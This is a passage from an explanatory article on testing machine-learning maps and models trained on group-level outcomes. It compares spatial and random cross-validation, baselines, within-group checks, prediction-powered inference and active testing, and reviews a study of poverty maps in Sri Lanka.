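If only 20 percent of the map is close to the training data, the true average error is 88. A spatial test that uses only distant places overestimates this at 100, while a random test on tightly clustered data greatly underestimates it at about 40.

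The central African inventories have dense clusters with large gaps between them. A reasonable R² is about 0.5 for an unmeasured square inside a cluster and near zero for a square more than 100 kilometres from any data. Rolf therefore argues that the two sides are partly answering different questions. Wadoux and colleagues want to know the accuracy of one map, while their opponents often want to know whether a model works in new places. Aiken and colleagues cite the Wadoux paper to justify their random splits because they were predicting within countries that already had surveys.

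Random samples are hard to get. Rolf notes that they are far from standard in this area of research, and researchers more often combine whatever data already exist. The sample must also consist of the same units as the predictions being evaluated. A random sample of counties gives an unbiased estimate of error on county averages, but estimating error on individual fields requires measuring fields.

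### Matching the test to the map

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, agree that only a random sample gives unbiased estimates. For researchers who can't collect one, they recommend making the test about as difficult as the predictions the model will have to make.

Their example of such a method measures difficulty by distance. The researcher calculates how far each place on the map is from the nearest training point, then divides the data for cross-validation so that the held-out points are at similar distances from the remaining points. The result resembles a random split if most of the map is close to a measured place, and a spatial holdout if the map covers a new region. Other researchers keep an ordinary split but weight the errors so that difficult predictions count for as much in the test as they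 do on the map.

To compare the methods, Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated and extended the simulation by Wadoux and colleagues. They predicted biomass in part of the Amazon basin from 28 variables, using four arrangements of training points: spread at random, missing from some areas, clustered, or entirely outside the region to be mapped. The researchers had simulated true values for the whole map, so they could compare each method's error estimate with the real error. They ran the experiment 100 times.

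Random cross-validation worked well for randomly spread points, but it tended to underestimate the error when much of the map was far from the data. Spatial blocks greatly overestimated the error when the points were spread randomly or almost randomly. The matched method gave reliable estimates for the first three arrangements.

All the cross-validation methods overestimated accuracy in the new region. Increasing the distance between training and test points can't reproduce conditions that are absent from the data. The estimates improved when the researchers excluded places whose climate and satellite readings differed too much from anything in the training data.

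These results support matching, with some reservations. Linnenbrink helped develop the matched method, so a comparison by other researchers would be useful. The simulated truth comes from an earlier biomass map, not from measured trees. Distance is also only a rough guide to how hard a prediction is, since a place 20 kilometres away may be across a mountain range.

### When location is a reasonable guide

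Using location can be reasonable. If a government has surveyed some villages and needs estimates for those in between, nearby survey results are good evidence. Interpolating from them is a standard method and can be hard to outperform.

In their aid simulations, Chi and colleagues compared their model with a method that used only an existing household survey. The method assigned each of the country's smallest administrative units the average wealth of its surveyed households, or the average from the nearest surveyed unit if it had none. The survey covered 185 of 387 units in Togo and 1,218 of 8,808 in Nigeria. The table shows how often each method was right about whether a household belonged to the poorest quarter. Random selection would be right 62.5 percent of the time.

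| Basis for choosing households | Togo | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Model, squares 2.4 km wide | 73% | 79% |
| Model, smallest administrative units | 73% | 78% |
| Survey, smallest units with gaps filled from the nearest | 76% | 83% |
| Survey, large units (prefectures or states) | 70% | 75% |

Chi and colleagues stress that their model allows finer targeting than surveys do. It beat survey averages for large units, but in both countries, filling the gaps from the nearest surveyed unit worked even better. An official with a recent survey might do well to start with that method. The model is more useful where no survey exists, although its errors are also larger far from surveyed areas.

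Location is less useful when the only outcomes are totals for large groups, because no nearby individual has a measured outcome. Interpolating between county averages, as Nejadshamsi and colleagues did for canola, may work for something that changes gradually, such as rainfall, but not for differences between adjacent fields.

Researchers can measure this limit if they have some individual outcomes. The *semivariance* at distance h is half the average squared difference between outcomes at places that far apart:

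γ(h) = ½ × average of (y at one place − y at a place h away)².

Suppose field yields have a variance of 400 across a region, and adjacent fields typically differ by 20 bushels per acre. The semivariance for adjacent fields is then ½ × 20² = 200. If it doesn't fall further at even shorter distances, location can explain at most

1 − 200 / 400 = 50 percent

of the variation, even with measured fields all around. The other half consists of differences between neighbours, which location can't predict. A model could therefore reach an R² of 0.5 on individual fields without any ability to say which of two adjacent fields yields more.

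Location is also a weak basis for detecting change, because it stays the same from year to year. If a wealth map relies mostly on where villages are, a village that has become richer since the training survey will still look poor. Ploton and colleagues similarly warn that their forest model wouldn't transfer to future conditions.

A geographic holdout can show whether a model's accuracy depends on nearby training data, but it doesn't test whether the model can predict yield differences between neighbouring fields. If rainfall and temperature affect yields in a new region as they did in the training regions, a model might predict every county average there correctly while giving all the fields in a county the same yield.

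## Tests to run when individual outcomes are few or missing

Developers who have only group outcomes usually test a model on groups held out of training. Arambepola, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *A simulation study of disaggregation regression for spatial disease mapping*, measured how well such a test predicts the quality of a detailed map. They simulated malaria cases on real maps of India and Madagascar, trained models on regional totals and compared the predictions with the simulated rate in every pixel. When the models lacked some of the factors behind the disease, accuracy on held-out regions correlated only moderately (0.52) with accuracy on pixels. Among roughly the worst tenth of pixel maps, more than half still had a correlation above 0.75 with the held-out regional rates.

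Several other tests need no individual outcomes, and each detects a different failure. The five-region disease example shows how they work. Model A uses only a person's region, and model B gives a yes or no based on symptoms.

### Comparing the model with location alone

One test is to train a second model on only coordinates or region names, then score both models on the same test data with the same metric. If the full model doesn't perform clearly better, location could account for its whole score.

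Model A is already a location-only baseline, and its R² on the published regional rates is 1.00. Model B fails the test because its R² is only 0.96, even though it predicts individuals far better. A model that fails may therefore still predict individuals well, but its group score is not evidence that it does.

Holding out each region in turn makes the test fairer to B. A baseline that averages the neighbouring regions' rates scores 0.80, and B now beats it. But the rates rise by 0.1 with each region from west to east, so a baseline that fits a straight line would predict every held-out rate exactly. Developers should try several baselines, because a weak one is easy to beat.

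A model that beats a good baseline uses information about the regions beyond their location, but it might still give everyone in a region the same prediction.

If individual outcomes exist for some places, the baseline can be each group's known average. In the malaria simulations, this baseline matched the pixels better than the trained model did surprisingly often when the groups were large. With India's states as groups and the most factors missing, it did so 45 percent of the time.

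### Checking whether predictions vary within groups

The next test needs only the predictions. It measures the share of their variance that lies within groups. For model A the share is zero, which proves that the model can't rank two people from the same region. For model B it is 95 percent.

A small spread also limits how accurate the predictions can be. If their standard deviation within a group is a fraction s of the outcomes' standard deviation, and s is below 1, then

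R² within the group ≤ 2s − s².

For yes-or-no outcomes, the group total gives the standard deviation of the outcomes. It is 0.46 in the first region, where 30 percent of people are ill. If a model's predictions there had a standard deviation of 0.05, s would be 0.11 and R² couldn't exceed about 0.21. The model could still rank people perfectly, because ranking doesn't depend on the size of the differences between predictions.

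A large spread within regions proves much less. One version of model A labels the correct number of people in each region but chooses them at random. About 92 percent of its variance lies within regions, although it has no skill at telling people in the same region apart.

Swapping features between people tests whether a model's predictions depend on individual symptoms. The evaluator exchanges the symptoms of two people from the same region, leaves their coordinates and other regional features unchanged, and runs the model again. Model B's predictions change with the symptoms, model A's stay the same, and the random labels are unrelated to the symptoms. Swapping one feature at a time shows which ones the model uses. Closely related features should be swapped together, because otherwise the model may receive combinations that never occur in reality.

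A model can pass both checks and still be wrong about everyone. In the earlier greenness and soil example, the model's predictions varied within counties and followed greenness perfectly, but they were in exactly the wrong order.

### Training on states and testing on counties

Researchers with outcomes at two levels can hide the finer ones. They train the model on state averages, predict each county, and check whether the predictions explain differences between counties in the same state. If y is a county's outcome, ŷ its prediction and ȳ the average outcome of the counties in its state, one suitable score is

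R² within states = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

Suppose officials merge the first two of the five regions and the last two, and publish rates of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.65 for the resulting areas. A version of model A that returns these rates has an R² of 0.90 on the original five regions, not far below B's 0.96. Within the merged areas, this version of A has an R² of 0 and B has an R² of 0.60. B's score is below 1 mainly because the formula also penalises errors in an area's overall level. B predicts a difference of 0.08 between the two regions in each merged pair, close to the true 0.10.

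In *Areal Disaggregation*, Wu, Lindgren and Hanson (2026) ran this kind of test on fertility in Kenya. They took a 2022 survey that recorded where people lived, hid the constituencies and trained two models on the 47 counties. They compared the models' estimates for 290 constituencies with those from a model that had the full locations. The correlations exceeded 0.9 across all constituencies but averaged 0.52 and 0.55 within counties.

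These within-county figures are rough because a county has only about six constituencies and the comparison values are estimates. All the models also used features such as night lights and household size, so some of the agreement may come from shared inputs.

Wu and colleagues tested the method in simulations, where they knew the true rates. The models recovered nearly all the differences within counties when these came from measured features or from unmeasured factors that changed smoothly across the map. Accuracy dropped sharply when each constituency also had its own random deviation. Adding more counties wouldn't solve this problem, because county data contain no information about which constituency has the higher deviation.

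Passing the test at one level supports predictions at the next level down only if the features relate to the outcome among fields in a county the same way they do among counties in a state, and no important new causes of variation appear at field level.

Repeating the test at several levels makes the assumption easier to judge. If a model's score within groups falls from states to counties and again from counties to townships, the score will probably be even lower for fields. A steady score is encouraging but doesn't prove that it will hold for fields.

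The accuracy of pixel predictions also depends on the size of the areas with aggregate labels. In the malaria simulations with the most factors missing, the correlation between predicted and true pixel rates was below 0.3 in 38 percent of India's states, which average 98,000 square kilometres. The correlation was consistently high for Madagascar's smallest units, which average 400 square kilometres.

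### Retraining on different groups

If the training data don't determine the individual predictions, a small change in the data may change them. *Label Stability in Multiple Instance Learning* (Cheplygina, Sørensen and colleagues, 2017) proposes testing for this by training the same type of model ten times, each time on a random 80 percent of the training groups, and comparing the individual predictions on one fixed test set.

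For two of these models, let n₁₁ be the number of individuals that both label positive, n₀₀ the number that both label negative, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers on which they disagree. The two measures of agreement are

S = (n₁₁ + n₀₀) / (n₁₁ + n₀₀ + n₁₀ + n₀₁)

S₊ = n₁₁ / (n₁₁ + n₁₀ + n₀₁).

S₊ is more informative than S when positives are rare, because models can agree about most individuals by labelling them negative. If two models each label a random 30 percent of the first region as ill, S is 58 percent but S₊ is 18 percent.

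Disagreement also sets a minimum error rate for yes-or-no predictions. Whenever two models disagree about a person, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree about 40 percent of people, their average error rate is at least 20 percent.

Cheplygina and colleagues tested several classifiers on molecules, breast tissue, photographs of the retina and lung scans. The classifier with the best group-level accuracy was often not the most stable in its individual predictions. In one scan of a patient with chronic lung disease, ten versions of a classifier all gave the correct diagnosis but flagged different parts of the lung, so a doctor could not have relied on the locations.

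Stable predictions can still be wrong. The same ten classifiers consistently missed one patch of damaged lung. Model A would pass a stability test because retraining it on the same published rates doesn't change its predictions, and a model that labels everyone positive would pass too.

### Calculating the range of possible accuracy

For yes-or-no outcomes, developers can use the earlier formula to calculate the limits on accuracy from only the group totals and the model's predictions.

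Model A gives everyone in a region the same answer, so its accuracy can be calculated from the totals alone, and both limits are 62 percent. For model B, the totals are consistent with any accuracy from 22 to 98 percent. A developer who chose the model with the higher guaranteed accuracy would pick A, even though B could be far more accurate, so wide bounds are a poor basis for choosing.

More detailed totals can narrow the range. Suppose officials also report that, in the first region, 250 of the 400 older people and 50 of the 600 younger people are ill. If model B is 90 percent accurate for both the ill and the healthy in each age group, it labels 240 older and 100 younger people as ill. Applying the formula to each age group raises B's minimum accuracy in the region from 36 to 54 percent and lowers its maximum from 96 to 94 percent. With enough breakdowns, B's overall minimum could rise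 above 62 percent, which would prove it is better than A.

*Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for calculating such limits. The method involves the features X, the true label Y and a weak label Z, such as the output of a keyword rule. It finds the lowest and highest accuracy, precision or recall consistent with how X varies with Z and how Y varies with Z, without requiring knowledge of how X and Y vary together.

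Group totals fit this framework if Z is the person's region. The published rates then give the relationship between Y and Z, which Maia Polo and colleagues otherwise have to estimate. If the rates are wrong, the limits can be wrong too.

### Labelling a random sample

A small number of individual labels can settle questions that no amount of group data can. For a random sample of n people, the standard error of a model's accuracy a is

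√(a(1 − a) / n).

With 100 people, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for model A's accuracy of 62 percent and 3 points for model B's 90 percent. The 28-point gap is nearly five times its standard error, so a sample this size would almost certainly be enough to identify the better model.

Comparing two models with similar accuracy requires far more labels. If their accuracy differs by 2 percentage points and they give different answers for 10 percent of people, it takes about 1,000 labelled people for the gap to equal two standard errors.

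Overall accuracy still combines how well a model distinguishes between groups with how well it distinguishes between people in the same group. Testing within-group skill requires at least two labelled people from the same group with different outcomes. A random sample of 100 people from a country with 3,000 equally populated counties would contain only one or two pairs from the same county.

A better design picks groups at random and then labels several people in each. In the five regions, a random pair of neighbours includes one ill and one healthy person 46 percent of the time, so about 110 pairs would give 50 usable comparisons. Model A would score exactly 50 percent on them because all its predictions are tied. Model B would score about 90 percent, with a standard error of 3 points.

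Labelling 20 people in one region gives many more comparisons, but they aren't independent because the same people appear in several of them. To account for this, an evaluator can score the model on the labelled people, then randomly shuffle its predictions within each region a thousand times and score each version. If the real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the model has some skill within regions.

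Neither design works if the labelled people are unrepresentative. Patients who visit a clinic may have clearer symptoms than other people in their region, which would make model B look better than it is.

### Correcting an average with a few labels

Researchers can also combine a small labelled sample with predictions for everyone. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the labelled people to measure a model's average error, then subtract that error from its average prediction:

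estimate = average prediction for N unlabelled people − average of (prediction − outcome) for n labelled people.

Suppose a new region of 100,000 people has no published disease rate, and 30 percent of them are ill. Model B predicts a rate of 34 percent. In a random sample of 100 people with known outcomes, its predictions average about 4 percentage points too high. Subtracting that error from 34 percent gives an estimate of about 30 percent.

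The standard error of the estimate is

√(variance of (prediction − outcome) / n + variance of predictions / N).

Here it is 3.1 points, compared with 4.6 for the average of the 100 labelled outcomes alone. Getting the same precision without the predictions would take about 210 labelled people. The method is valid for any model, as long as the labelled and unlabelled people come from the same population and the model didn't train on the labelled sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues also extend it to some cases where the populations differ.

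The correction improves the estimated rate but not the individual predictions. Subtracting 4 points from everyone's score leaves people in the same order, and model B still misses the same ill people and flags the same healthy ones.

Model A would have to predict the same number for everyone in the new region, perhaps a neighbouring region's rate. That number cancels out of the formula, so the estimate is the average of the labelled outcomes, which is unbiased but does not depend on the model's predictions.

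Bad predictions can make the estimate less precise. If model B's answers were randomly shuffled among the people in the region, the standard error would rise to 6.6 points, higher than it would be without the model. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by adjusting the weight given to the predictions, which can be zero.

Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, connect this approach to an older one from medicine, in which researchers use a cheap measurement in place of an outcome that is expensive or slow to measure. Their method first learns from the labelled sample how true outcomes relate to the predictions and to characteristics such as age. This step can make the final estimate more precise, but the estimate is still an average or a similar summary of the population, such as a regression coefficient.

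Improving the individual predictions requires a different method. *Prediction-Powered Regression via Calibration* (Su, Zhou and Huang, 2026) first trains a model on the labelled sample to predict the true outcome from a person's features and an existing, possibly inaccurate prediction. It then uses that model to correct the predictions for a much larger sample, and trains a final model on the corrected values.

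This helps when the existing predictions contain information that the features don't, and when the correction is easier to learn than the outcome. Model A's predictions would add nothing if region were already one of the features. Su and colleagues recommend using a separate labelled sample to decide how much weight, if any, to give the corrected predictions.

### Choosing which cases to label

When labels are expensive, developers can choose the people whose labels would be most informative instead of sampling at random. But an obvious choice, such as labelling the cases a model is least sure about, makes the model look worse than it is.

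Suppose a model is unsure about 200 of 1,000 people. It is wrong about 40 percent of them and 5 percent of the other 800, so its true error rate is 12 percent. If a developer labels 80 of the uncertain people and 20 of the others, the expected error rate in the sample is 33 percent. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the population corrects the expected estimate to 12 percent.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, do this one label at a time. If the developer plans to label M of N people, and picks the mth person with probability q from those left, that person's error gets the weight

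v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

Under plain random sampling, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. People with a higher chance of selection get a lower weight. The weighted average is unbiased as long as everyone has some chance of selection, and it is most precise when q is proportional to the expected error.

Estimating that expected error is difficult when the model relies on a shortcut, because it may assign high confidence to wrong predictions. Kossen and colleagues generally advise against using the tested model to choose the cases. They prefer a separate model, ideally of a different type, retrained as new labels arrive. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the computation needed to choose cases and estimates the accuracy of the test result as testing proceeds.

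A developer who only wants to find the best of several models needs fewer labels, because people for whom all the models give the same answer don't help to separate them. Models A and B give different answers for about 40 percent of people, and B is right in 85 percent of those cases. If the developer labelled ten of these people at random, there would be a 99 percent chance that B was right about more than half of them.

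*All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to large collections of classifiers. The method tracks the probability that each classifier is the best and repeatedly labels the case expected to most reduce uncertainty about which is best. Across more than 1,500 classifiers and 16 datasets, it needed up to 94 percent fewer labels than the strongest competing method to find the best classifier.

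That is the largest saving, and typical savings are smaller. If every candidate relies on the same location shortcut, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the method rarely selects people for labeling when the candidates agree on them. It would then find the best candidate without revealing that all of them are poor. Labeling a few randomly chosen people as well guards against this.

### Evaluating a model trained on surrogate labels

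Sometimes the labelled people come from a different population than the one where the model will be used. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (Shi, Liu and Zhou, 2026) estimates how well a model trained on surrogate labels would predict true outcomes in the target population. It combines three separate samples: a small one with true labels, a larger one with surrogate labels, and an unlabelled one from the target population.

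The method gives more weight to labelled people who resemble the target population. It also corrects for errors in the estimated models, including errors that move people across the cutoff between yes and no.

They tested it in two settings where they could reveal the true labels afterwards. The first used Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models, with other language models' judgements as surrogate labels. The second used California census records to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, with a language model's guesses as surrogate labels.

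| | Chatbot Arena | Income |
|---|---|---|
| People or comparisons with true labels | 2,816 | 447 |
| With surrogate labels | 3,590 | 552 |
| Estimated AUROC in the target population | 0.848 | 0.866 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.814–0.881 | 0.822–0.911 |
| AUROC after revealing the true labels | 0.810–0.812 | 0.855 |

The income estimate was close, and much better than the 0.707 from an uncorrected calculation. The Chatbot Arena estimate was somewhat too high, and the later scores fell just below its confidence interval. Shi and colleagues note that the two figures measure slightly different things, because the estimate is for an ideal version of the model and the later scores are for the version they trained.

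The method assumes that cases with the same features have the same chance of a positive outcome in the true-label sample and in the target population. Geographic data can easily violate this assumption, for example when equally green fields have different soil. As with voter turnout, a good AUROC for the whole population doesn't show that the model predicts well within groups.

### Scoring decisions in Sri Lanka

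An official may care less about a model's average error than about who would get help because of it. Suppose a clinic can treat 1,000 of the 5,000 people in the five regions. Using model A, it would treat everyone in the last region, and 700 of them would be ill. Using model B, it could pick 1,000 people at random from those flagged as ill, and about 900 would be ill. But if the clinic had to choose one whole region, it would correctly choose the last one with either model, so model B's advantage depends on whether the clinic can select individuals.

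Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, score maps of Sri Lanka this way. They ranked the country's 13,985 smallest administrative units by a wealth index based on housing and possessions in the 2012 census. They then used a random forest to predict which units were poorest from mobile phone records and satellite data. The score is the share of the truly poorest quarter that a programme would reach by selecting the quarter the model ranked poorest.

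| Method and test | Share of the poorest quarter found |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 25% |
| Darkest places at night | 45% |
| Random forest, random split | 87% |
| Random forest, larger districts held out | 83% |
| Random forest, Western Province held out | 94% |
| Random forest, Northern Province held out | 46% |

The last two rows measure how well the model finds the poorest quarter within one province after training on the other eight. A national programme might do well with this map, but a programme in the Northern Province would miss more than half of its target places.

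Some of the comparisons are weak. The researchers also tried selecting the most densely populated places, which found only 1.6 percent of the poorest quarter. Since the poorest places in Sri Lanka are mostly rural, selecting the least dense places would have been a more natural baseline. They also don't report a location-only baseline, so it isn't clear how much of the 83 percent they could have achieved with just a map of neighbouring districts' wealth.

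The scores for the combined model may also be too high because of a data leak. The random forest used features that a neural network had extracted from satellite images, and Algama and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish whether this network was trained on wealth data from the test districts.

The biggest limitation is the wealth index. When the researchers compared it with an official estimate of consumption poverty, 17 of the 25 poorest districts by consumption were also among the 25 poorest by the index. A programme that chose the 25 poorest districts using the census index itself, with no prediction error, would therefore miss eight of the 25 poorest by consumption. The official estimate has its own errors and partly relies on the same census.

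The study supports the claim that phone and satellite data can find places with few assets, at least in 2012 and 2013. It doesn't show how many consumption-poor places the model would find, because the researchers didn't compare its predictions with consumption data. It also doesn't test the choice of households within a place. The score weights every unit equally, whatever its population, so the number of poor people reached is unknown.

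### Which test catches which failure

| Test | Data needed | Failure it can catch | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-only baseline | Group outcomes and locations | A group score that location alone could explain | A model that predicts new groups well but not their members |
| Variation within groups | Predictions only | The same prediction for everyone in a group | Random or reversed differences |
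| Feature swaps | The model and individual features | Predictions that ignore individual features | Features used in the wrong direction |
| Training on coarser groups | Outcomes at two levels | No skill one level below the training data | Loss of skill further down |
| Retraining | Group outcomes | Individual predictions that depend on the choice of training groups | A stable shortcut |
| Accuracy bounds | Group totals and yes-or-no predictions | Accuracy that can't reach the required level | Most errors, when the range is wide |
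| Random labelled sample | About 100 individual outcomes for a large gap | Poor overall accuracy | Lack of skill within groups |
| Several labels per group | Often 200 or more individual outcomes | Poor ranking within groups | Problems in groups unlike those sampled |
| Prediction-powered inference | A random labelled sample and many predictions | A biased average | Wrong individual predictions |
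| Labelling disagreements | Several models and a few outcomes | Choosing the worse model | A mistake that all the models share |
| Decision score | Reference outcomes for the units a programme selects | Missing the places or people it should reach | Errors in the reference data |
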